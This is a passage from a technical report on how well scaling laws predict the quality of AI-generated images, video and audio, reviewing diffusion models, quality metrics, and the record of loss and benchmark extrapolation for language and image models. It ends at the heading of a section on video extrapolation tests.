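# How Predictable Is the Quality of AI-Generated Images, Video and Audio? Extrapolating Progress from Scaling Laws

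## What would it take to predict the quality of generated media?

Generative AI models produce images, video or sound, usually from a written description called a prompt. Developers train them on large collections of existing media, and bigger models with more training data have tended to give better output. Researchers describe part of this tendency with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to a set of smaller training runs that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. A developer can use such a formula to decide how large a model to build. Using it to predict how good generated media will look and sound in a year or two is harder, because the error it predicts is a technical measure that viewers never see.

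### How the generators work

Many image and video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out a training procedure that is short enough to give in full:

1. Take a real image from the training set.
2. Pick a noise level at random, from 1 (almost clean) to 1,000 (almost pure static).
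3. Mix that much random noise into the image.
4. Give the network the mixture and the noise level, and have it estimate the noise.
5. Square the difference between the estimate and the true noise, and adjust the network slightly to shrink it.

To generate an image, the program reverses this process. It starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats this 1,000 times. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the picture as emerging from coarse to fine. In flow matching, a newer variant, the network learns to predict the direction of travel along a straight line between a noise sample and a real image. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of image models at the video company Luma AI, generates images this way in 50 steps.

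Most of these systems work on a compressed version of the image, which a separate network called an autoencoder produces. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) uses an autoencoder that reduces a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. The diffusion model cuts this compressed version into small patches, called tokens. The autoencoder's other half turns the finished result back into pixels, but the generator cannot restore any detail the autoencoder loses.

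A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. At each step, the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. High guidance usually gives a closer match to the prompt, while low guidance gives images that are closer, as a group, to real ones. The same trained model, with the same training error, can therefore produce visibly different images depending on the guidance scale chosen after training.

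An autoregressive generator works more like a language model. Its autoencoder represents an image as a sequence of codes from a fixed list, and the model samples these one at a time, each conditioned on those before it. *Progressive Checkerboards for Autoregressive Multiscale Image Generation* (2026) writes the probability of a whole image as a product: P(z₁)·P(z₂|z₁)· … ·P(z_N|z₁, …, z_(N−1)). The usual order is row by row, as in reading. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into its general model GPT-4o, and heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* reports that OpenAI described the system as autoregressive, unlike its diffusion-based DALL·E models.

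Both designs break one impossible problem (the probability of every possible picture) into many smaller ones, but in each case the smaller problems differ from one another. Gu (2024) argues in *Several questions of visual generation in 2024* that language divides well because a phrase behaves much the same wherever it appears in a text. Image patches are less consistent. The last patch of one row comes just before the first patch of the next row in the sequence, but the two are on opposite sides of the picture. Diffusion divides the work by noise level instead, and removing heavy noise is a rather different task from removing a little. This is one reason to test scaling laws on images separately rather than assume that the results for text carry over.

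### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

The loss is the error that training reduces. For a diffusion model, it is the average squared difference in step 5 above, or the equivalent for the direction of travel. For an autoregressive model, it is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the code that came next. Researchers usually report the validation loss, which is the loss on images held back from training, and they have to average it over many images. In one of Chickering and colleagues' runs, the random variation from one batch of images to the next was four to seven times larger than the real improvement over 10,000 training steps.

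Losses are comparable only between models that share the same set-up. An autoencoder that preserves more detail gives the diffusion model a harder prediction task but can still lead to better pictures, so a lower loss in one company's model than in another's is very weak evidence that its pictures are better.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and their count, N, usually measures a model's size. Training tokens are the patches or codes that the model processes during training, and D is their number. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. A common estimate is C = 6ND, which *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) also uses for diffusion models. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass, which works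 out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

By this rule, training a model with 2 billion parameters on 400 billion image tokens takes 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. *Abra* uses 1,024 tokens for a 512-by-512 image, and at that rate the model processes about 390 million images, counting repeats. The same compute could train a larger model on fewer images, or a smaller one on more. Chickering and colleagues estimate that the compute-optimal split, the one with the lowest loss, is roughly 200 image tokens per parameter, which is the ratio in this example.

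### The form of a scaling law

Most scaling laws for media models have the form

L(x) = L₀ + A·x^(−α)

Here x is the quantity the developer increases (parameters, data or compute), and L(x) is the loss at that value. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large x gets. Some of it reflects uncertainty in the task itself, since nobody can recover the exact noise from a heavily noised image, and many different patches could plausibly follow the ones already drawn. The remaining term, A·x^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its initial size, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it falls as x grows.

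Suppose, as an invented example, that L₀ is 0.50, A is 0.80 and α is 0.301, which means each tenfold increase in x halves the reducible loss.

| x | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.30 | – |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Each tenfold increase in x removes the same share of what is left, so the gains shrink. Raising x from 1 to 10 adds 9 units and yields a gain of 0.40, while raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 9,000 units and yields a gain of 0.05.

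Real measurements look similar. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, trained video models of eleven sizes on footage from car cameras. Growing the model about twelvefold, from 1.6 to 19.7 million parameters, cut the loss by 0.0375, while growing it more than eightfold, from 135 million to 1.1 billion, cut it by only 0.0139. Their fitted exponent for model size is 0.2125, so multiplying the parameters by ten removes about 39% of the reducible loss.

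The "irreducible" floor depends on what else stays fixed. The fitted floor is 0.078 when the 1.1-billion-parameter driving model is only trained for longer, about 0.060 when models get larger at a fixed amount of training, and about 0.052 when size and training grow together. All three are estimates of a level that no run has reached, and a forecast far beyond the data depends heavily on them.

### What "quality" means and how people measure it

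A generated image can be good in one way and bad in another. It can look real but ignore half the prompt or contain illegible lettering. A model can also lack variety, producing a thousand convincing portraits that all show much the same face. Video must also stay consistent over time (a car should keep its shape from one frame to the next) and obey physics (the car should not drive through a wall). People's preferences are a separate measure, since viewers may like an image that is neither realistic nor faithful to its prompt.

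Researchers who collect ratings therefore ask about different aspects of quality separately. *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (2026) had 33 people give clips separate scores for spatial quality (judging the video as a series of stills), temporal quality (flicker and smoothness of motion) and match to the text. These qualities can improve at different rates as models grow. In five-second driving clips, Besnier and colleagues found that models with under 20 million parameters got the overall layout of the scene right but soon lost track of objects. The 1.1-billion-parameter models broke down after about 2.5 seconds, and only the 9-billion-parameter ones stayed coherent to the end. Someone judging single frames would have seen a much smaller difference between the models.

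There are three broad ways to measure quality, and automatic scores are the cheapest. The best known is FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). CLIPScore uses a separate network to rate how well an image matches its prompt. *DiT-Air* (2025) also uses PickScore, a similar rating from a network trained on real users' choices.

Task tests check an image for particular things. If the prompt asks for two red apples, for example, GenEval runs an object detector over the image to check that both apples are there and are red. Other tests have a language model turn the prompt into questions and a vision model answer them from the image. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) reports that detectors do poorly on artistic styles missing from their training data, and that the question-based tests mostly check whether the prompt's contents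 are present, often overlooking distortion.

The third way is to ask people to choose between two outputs. Marjit and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, but also subjective, expensive and hard to scale. The wording of the question matters too. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, asked raters separate questions about faithfulness to the prompt, looks and spelling. Public arenas combine many blind votes into a rating called the arena score, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

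### The chain from inputs to a product

To forecast quality from a planned amount of compute, a forecaster has to predict the loss from the compute, scores from the loss, and human judgement from the scores. The forecaster must also allow for whatever the developer does between training and release. If, for illustration, each of these four steps had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole forecast would be right about 66% of the time.

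Scaling laws predict loss from inputs. Predicting scores from loss is less reliable, and the evidence on it seems at first to conflict. Ho and colleagues trained the same kind of network with two versions of the loss. The mathematically exact version fit the data slightly better by the standard statistical measure (3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75) but produced much worse pictures (an FID of 13.51 against 3.17). They found that most of what the statistical measure counts is detail too fine to see. Four years later, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper reported that validation loss correlated highly with GenEval and with human preference.

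I think the two results fit together once one looks at what varied.

Ho and colleagues changed the definition of the loss, while *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* kept one definition and changed the model's size and the length of training. A lower loss is decent evidence of better images when only scale differs, but poor evidence when the loss is also defined differently. There are exceptions even when only scale differs. When Besnier and colleagues increased model size from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, three of their four automatic scores improved, but the fourth worsened from 33.9 to 37.2.

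Scores can also stop matching the quality people see. Viewers tend to like colourful images, so networks trained on viewers' choices score them highly. *Guidance Matters* (2026) points out that a large guidance scale produces such saturated images. A developer can therefore raise the score by increasing that one setting, without any new training and perhaps without improving the images.

Training loss also doesn't reflect the changes developers make between training and release. The Stable Diffusion 3 team tuned its largest model on human preferences, which raised its overall GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.71 but lowered its score for object position from 0.40 to 0.34. Products now add further steps around the model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a "thinking mode" can reason about a prompt and search the web before it produces the final image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT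 Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks that refuse some prompts and block some finished images.

### Forecasting one run and forecasting the best model

A developer planning a single training run knows the method, the data and the budget, and can fit a curve to smaller models of the same design. In the driving study, Besnier and colleagues used such a curve to predict a loss of 0.0753 for their 9-billion-parameter model before training it, and the model reached 0.0781. It was eight times the size of the largest model used to fit the curve, a ratio known as the extrapolation factor. They correctly report the error as 3.6%, but it is much larger relative to the improvement they predicted. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828, so they predicted an improvement of 0.0075 and got 0.0047, a little under two thirds of it. They attribute the gap to a lower learning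 rate (the size of each adjustment in training), which they needed to keep the large model stable.

Someone predicting the best public model a year ahead does not know which company will build it, by what method, with how much compute, or when it will come out. Often such details are unknown even for current models. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives no parameter count or training compute, so an outsider has no value of x to put into the formula. Methods also change, so a curve fitted to DALL·E's diffusion models would not have applied to an autoregressive generator inside a language model, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) calls "significantly more capable" than the DALL·E 3 series.

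The quality of the best public model is in one respect easier to predict than that of a single company's next model, because a failed run doesn't lower the record and a rival may still beat it. This helps more with predicting the direction of progress than its timing or the size of each step. For most of 2026 up to April, OpenAI and Google had traded first place on the Image Arena leaderboard by narrow margins. ChatGPT Images 2.0 then took the top spot within 12 hours of its launch, 242 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. On the usual Elo scale, a lead that large means winning about four in five votes against the runner-up. The narrow leads of the preceding months gave no indication of such a jump.

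## How well has scaling-law extrapolation worked for language models, and where has it failed?

Researchers have extrapolated scaling laws for language models since 2020, so language has the longest record of forecasts to check. Developers have often predicted a larger model's loss to within a few percent by fitting a curve to their own smaller runs. Predictions of what the larger model can do have been much less accurate, and the most influential early advice about how to allocate compute was wrong.

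### How to split a compute budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained autoregressive models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Loss fell as a power law as parameters, data or compute grew, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for model size was 0.076, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. Their formulas had no term for irreducible loss, though they noted that the curves would have to flatten somewhere above zero.

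"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended spending extra compute mostly on model size. It estimated that, for a compute budget C, the optimal model size grows as C^0.73 and the training data as C^0.27. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would build a model about five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. Developers did roughly this: OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on 300 billion tokens.

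Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They found instead that the exponents for model size and data were both near 0.5, so the two should grow at the same rate. The difference between the two rules grows with compute. For a thousandfold increase, the earlier exponent of 0.73 implies a model 155 times larger, compared with 32 times larger for an exponent of 0.50.

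To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points ahead of Gopher. One of their three fitting methods used budgets only up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so applying it to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP meant extrapolating about 190-fold in compute. Chinchilla's results are good evidence that Gopher was too big for its data, but weaker evidence for the exact ratio of parameters to tokens, because the test compares only two ways of splitting the budget.

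### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which developers usually lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. Partway through a long schedule, the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to stop there, so short training looks less useful than it is.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found that it accounts for little of the gap. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, first reproducing Kaplan's set-up and then correcting one suspected cause at a time. The table shows their results on one of two datasets, and its last column is calculated from the exponent.

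| Set-up (each row keeps the corrections above it, except as noted) | Exponent for model size | Growth in model size for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 47× |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 26× |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 16× |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 14× |
| Tune settings for each model size (without decay) | 0.50 | 10× |

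The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up is an opening stretch in which the learning rate rises from near zero, and it was so long that small models reached their best use of compute before it ended. (Kaplan and colleagues' own exponent was 0.88 before they adjusted it for batch size, the amount of data per training step, and arrived at 0.73.)

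In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed the Chinchilla formula was true and used it to simulate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range. They counted parameters as Kaplan had, without the embedding tables that convert tokens into numbers. The simulated data gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78 for the relation between compute and the best model size. With parameters counted this way, the relation isn't a power law for small models, and Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a straight line to a short section of a curve.

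Both explanations attribute part of the gap to parameter counting, but they divide the rest differently. The close fit of the wrong exponent is more worrying for a forecaster. When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's exponent, the power law explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the data (an R² of 0.998 or 0.999), yet the slope still failed at larger scale.

### The error in the Chinchilla fit

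Hoffmann and colleagues' third method produced the formula that most later work uses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their constants differed from the published ones by far more than chance would explain. The two middle columns below come from putting Chinchilla's model size and amount of training data into each formula.

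| Fit | Irreducible loss | Predicted loss for Chinchilla | Reducible part | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.92 | 0.23 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 0.16 | about 20 |

Two faults caused the difference. The program that searched for the best constants stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, as they confirmed. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The early stop also made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave the exponent for model size as between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, while the original team had probably done fewer than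 500.

This did little practical harm, because the other two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter and Chinchilla used that ratio. (The ratio is specific to text; Chickering and colleagues' estimate for images is ten times as high.) The differences in the table matter more for forecasting. The two fits are based on nearly the same runs, and their values for Chinchilla's total loss differ by less than 3%, but the published fit leaves about 45% more room for improvement.

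### Predicting GPT-4

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, its flagship model of March 2023. OpenAI predicted the model's loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is compute, to smaller models that used the same methods and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run. OpenAI describes the accuracy as high but gives no percentage.

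The company also predicted part of a coding score. HumanEval is a set of short Python problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

This time the smaller models used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 scored below the forecast.

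This is an impressive prediction of one planned run, but its scope is narrow. The logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined, so the method only works on problems that the small models already solve occasionally. That excludes the abilities that would surprise people most. OpenAI also chose which predictions to publish. It withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so nobody outside the company could have made the forecast or can check it now.

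Later work has applied the same form to other tests, where the fitted curve depends on how success is defined. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. The fitted exponent rises with k, so the same models follow a steeper curve when they get more attempts.

### Sudden jumps and reversals

Some task scores stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb quickly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By that definition, an emergent ability cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, reports that the 2022 paper's appendix lists 137 examples. The review also describes a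 chart of eight abilities that appear rapidly at around 10²² FLOP.

In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer, the model gets each digit right independently, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. Raising the accuracy per digit from 50% to 80% moves the score from 0.1% to 11%, and raising it to 95% moves the score to 60%. A test with partial credit would show the underlying skill improving steadily.

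That can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores on two exams, MMLU and C-Eval, at intermediate points in training. It uses plain accuracy and two graded measures, one of which is the probability the model gave to the correct choice. All three measures stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. Forecasters can use a graded score to anticipate a jump in accuracy when partial credit smooths the curve, but the graded scores on these two exams gave no early warning, so forecasters could find the threshold only after some model had crossed it.

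Scores can also fall as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. A 2022 contest offered prizes of up to $100,000 for tasks that show it and found real cases (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). But extrapolating those declines to larger models would also have been a mistake. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven prize tasks, performance recovered in sufficiently large models. With one worked example in the prompt, the trend became U-shaped or flat on all eleven. OpenAI found a similar reversal in GPT-4 on one of the contest's tasks, Hindsight Neglect.

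The effect also appears on individual questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares models of up to 405 billion parameters and finds that larger ones did worse on 115 of 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. The share ranged from 3.9% of problems on a science and maths test to 11.3% on a set of yes-or-no questions. A benchmark's average score can therefore rise smoothly with model size while scores on a minority of its questions fall.

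### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A year after the "mirage" paper, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a predictable loss turns into an unpredictable exam mark. They used five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Scoring one question takes four steps:

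1. Compute the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the answers on offer, so that the offered answers add up to 100%.
4. Mark the question right if the correct answer has the highest share.

On ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, the log-probability in step 1 had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. After step 3, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and after step 4 even fewer did.

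Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer of four a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if the other three have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.6. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability of the strongest wrong answer to every question, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probability on wrong answers could vary by orders of magnitude at a given probability for the right one. The errors do not cancel when averaged over many questions. Switching to the Brier score, a graded measure, did not help because it also depends on the wrong answers. A blind vote between two images has a similar structure, since the result depends on the rival image as well as the model's own.

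### How often the link from loss to tasks holds

Researchers may have picked out odd tasks to show these failures. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) estimated how common the problem is. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and checked whether each task's score followed a straight line after they transformed the loss in the standard way. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to read, or had no trend.

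The trend could also change when the task stayed the same, because validation loss depends on which text researchers hold back to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared two choices, ordinary web pages and a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, models trained on two different web datasets followed the same line when loss was measured on web pages, but one dataset looked much better than the other when it was measured on code. On CoQA, which tests answers to questions in a conversation, switching from web pages to code reversed which dataset looked better.

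Two research groups tested models on ten of the same tasks, and their results showed clearly different trends on three. CommonsenseQA scores rose along a clean line in one group's results but changed direction in the other's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one group's results because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

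The 39% measures how well a line fits, not the size of the forecast error, and a noisy task can still improve with scale. The earlier study also found that averaging over dozens of tasks gives a clearer trend than any single task. Lourie and colleagues say that scaling laws for tasks are unreliable under current practice, but that better methods may fix this.

Some of the same researchers have since built one. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on the histories of 144 public training runs. The network uses a model's scores over the first 20% of its training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, to predict its scores for the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than the 3.56 points for the usual logistic law, an S-shaped curve from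 loss to score. The logistic law did worse even though it was given the true future loss as an input.

About 90% of the gain came from using past scores with a flexible model, and the rest came from the token probabilities. The network's error bars were also close to accurate, with its 80% ranges containing the true score 77.6% of the time. When used to predict which of two training runs would end up better on a task, it was right 76.6% of the time, against 50% for chance. Hu and colleagues tested it only on tasks with a simple accuracy score. It needs a run that is already one fifth complete, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but is of little help in forecasting a model that nobody has started to train.

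### A forecast that was too slow

Extrapolation can underestimate progress as well as overestimate it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put the best model's horizon at about one hour and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

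At that rate, twenty months allows just under three doublings, from 1 hour to about 7 hours by November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports up to 27 hours for public models. Growth from 1 to 27 hours in twenty months means doubling about every 4.2 months, and METR estimates the current doubling time at 3.6 months.

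METR changed the task set in between, and the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The two numbers are therefore not strictly comparable, but a fourfold gap is still large. The seven-month trend was fitted to calendar time alone, with no term for compute or method, so it could continue only if everything driving it kept growing at the old pace. METR had noted in 2025 that progress might have sped up during 2024. A forecaster who gave more weight to the latest year would have come closer, but would have relied on far fewer models.

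### How fits go wrong

That choice of window is a general problem, and it can cause large errors even when the Chinchilla formula is used to predict loss. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested the formula on two large grids of training runs. Inside the range of the fit, the average error was about 0.8% on both. For models that were both larger and trained on more data than any in the fit, the error rose to 2.5% on one grid and 5.2% on the other. When the researchers fitted the formula only to runs that used little compute (small models, or larger ones trained briefly), the errors reached 9.8% and 14.6%.

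A 5% error in loss is large relative to the improvement still possible, because much of the loss is irreducible. On Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, 5% of Chinchilla's loss is about 0.10, and further scaling could remove at most 0.16.

Videau and colleagues trace part of the error to the plus sign between the size and data terms. Adding the terms implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one, and in the measured losses it helped the large one more. They raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k:

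L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Fitted to the same low-compute runs, the new version had errors of 1.5% and 1.2%. On one of the full grids, however, it reduced the error on the longest extrapolations only slightly, from 2.5% to 2.3%, so the form of the equation is only part of the problem.

Forecasts are less reliable when the curve is fitted to few points. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, warn that researchers who fit a curve to one family of models often have only three to five models to use. Five points are too few to estimate a floor, a starting level and an exponent with any confidence, especially when the scores are noisy. Zhang and colleagues found that published scores for the same model on the same task typically varied by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending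 on the prompt, the model version and the number of questions. Many forecasts also give a single best curve with no range around it, which *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises because the extrapolations are inherently uncertain.

Poor tuning distorts the scaling curve in a direction that depends on which models are poorly tuned. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, better settings lowered the loss substantially for small models but only slightly for larger ones. A developer who leaves the small models untuned will therefore see the loss fall too steeply with scale and expect too much from the large run. The opposite can happen when the large run has compromised settings, as Besnier and colleagues found when they had to lower the learning rate of their 9-billion-parameter driving model.

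Finally, the curve may change slope. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula made of several power laws with smooth transitions between them, and reports that a few breaks are often enough to describe a whole curve and extrapolate it accurately. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a simpler formula, with two power-law terms in compute added to a shared floor. With enough segments, the broken formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit to past runs is weak evidence that it will predict the next one. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the broken formula's errors on unfamiliar model families were about four times those on new runs of familiar ones, much like the plain logistic law's. If the next break lies beyond the largest model trained so far, the existing runs may not reveal it.

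## How accurately can the training loss of image, video and audio models be extrapolated?

Extrapolation of training loss has been tested much less for media models than for language models. Several groups have fitted curves to the loss of image, video and speech models, but few have then trained a much larger model and compared its loss with the forecast. In those few tests, the forecasts came within 5% of the actual loss. The errors are larger as a percentage of the part of the loss that scaling can remove.

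That distinction goes back to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which covered images and video among other data. In each domain, the loss fell towards a floor specific to that domain, and the reducible loss, the part above the floor, fell as a power law in compute. Under plausible assumptions, the floor estimates the entropy of the data, or how unpredictable the data would be even to a perfect model. The reducible loss approximates the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the real one. Diffusion models minimise a squared error, so this interpretation does not apply to them exactly, but for them too, only the reducible loss measures how far a model falls short of the best possible one.

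### Fits to image models

Most later studies find the best model size with an IsoFLOP analysis. The researchers fix a compute budget and train models of several sizes, giving each as much data as the budget allows. The small models lack capacity and the large ones are trained on too little data, so plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve, with the best size at the bottom. The researchers repeat this at several budgets and fit a power law to the best sizes.

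*Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (Liang et al., 2024) extrapolates the training loss of text-to-image diffusion models. According to Chickering and colleagues, it fits its scaling law to budgets below 10¹⁹ FLOP and extrapolates to 10²¹ FLOP, at least 100 times as much compute. At that budget, its formula recommends a model of roughly 0.8 billion parameters.

Chickering and colleagues used more compute, from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, and trained six models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters. They kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, so they could treat a checkpoint from the middle of a run as a shorter run. The loss followed a power law in compute at each ratio of data to parameters. They did not train a larger model to test the curve, but published fits that leave out one model or another, which show how much the forecast depends on the choice of data. The last three columns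 below are calculated from their constants.

| Models in the fit | Fitted floor | Exponent | Loss at 10²² FLOP | Loss at 10²⁴ FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.387 | 0.037 | 0.597 | 0.564 | 0.033 |
| Without the smallest | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.596 | 0.559 | 0.037 |
| Without the largest | 0.462 | 0.053 | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.029 |

The three curves are almost indistinguishable at 10²² FLOP, where the data end. With 100 times more compute, their predictions of total loss are still within 2% of each other, but the largest predicted gain is about a quarter bigger than the smallest. The curves differ much more in how much improvement they allow in the long run. The researchers' preferred fit, which leaves out the smallest model, implies that nearly all of the loss is reducible, while the fit that leaves out the largest model implies that less than a quarter of it is.

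A loss floor near zero is almost certainly too low, because some error would remain with any amount of compute. The network in this study has to predict the difference between the noise and the clean image. When the input is a clean image, it contains no information about the noise, so the network can only predict the noise's average. Likewise, an input of pure noise contains no information about the image.

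Chickering and colleagues also split the loss into ten bands by noise level, and each band followed a power law with its own exponent. The sum of power laws with different exponents is not a power law. As compute grows, the bands that improve slowly make up a larger share of the remaining loss, so the total flattens on a log-log plot. A single exponent fitted to the total is therefore an average over the range of compute in the data, and extrapolating it far beyond that range will tend to overestimate progress.

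Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, a study from Adobe Research, had enough runs to fit the full Chinchilla formula, which Chickering and colleagues could not pin down with six models. The Adobe models are mixtures of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token, and N counts only those activated parameters. The image fit covers 36 runs at 29 model sizes, with compute from 3.2 × 10¹⁷ to 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP:

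L(N, D) = 0.126 + 5.28·N^(−0.315) + 33.8·D^(−0.336)

The median error was 0.19%, rising to 0.22% when the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its loss from the others. By this formula, the best model for 10²¹ FLOP has a loss of 0.139, of which 0.013 is reducible, so a 0.22% error in the total is about 2% of the reducible part. The fit is very good, but leaving out one of 29 sizes mostly tests interpolation, because the remaining data usually include sizes on either side of the missing one.

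### Extrapolation tests on video

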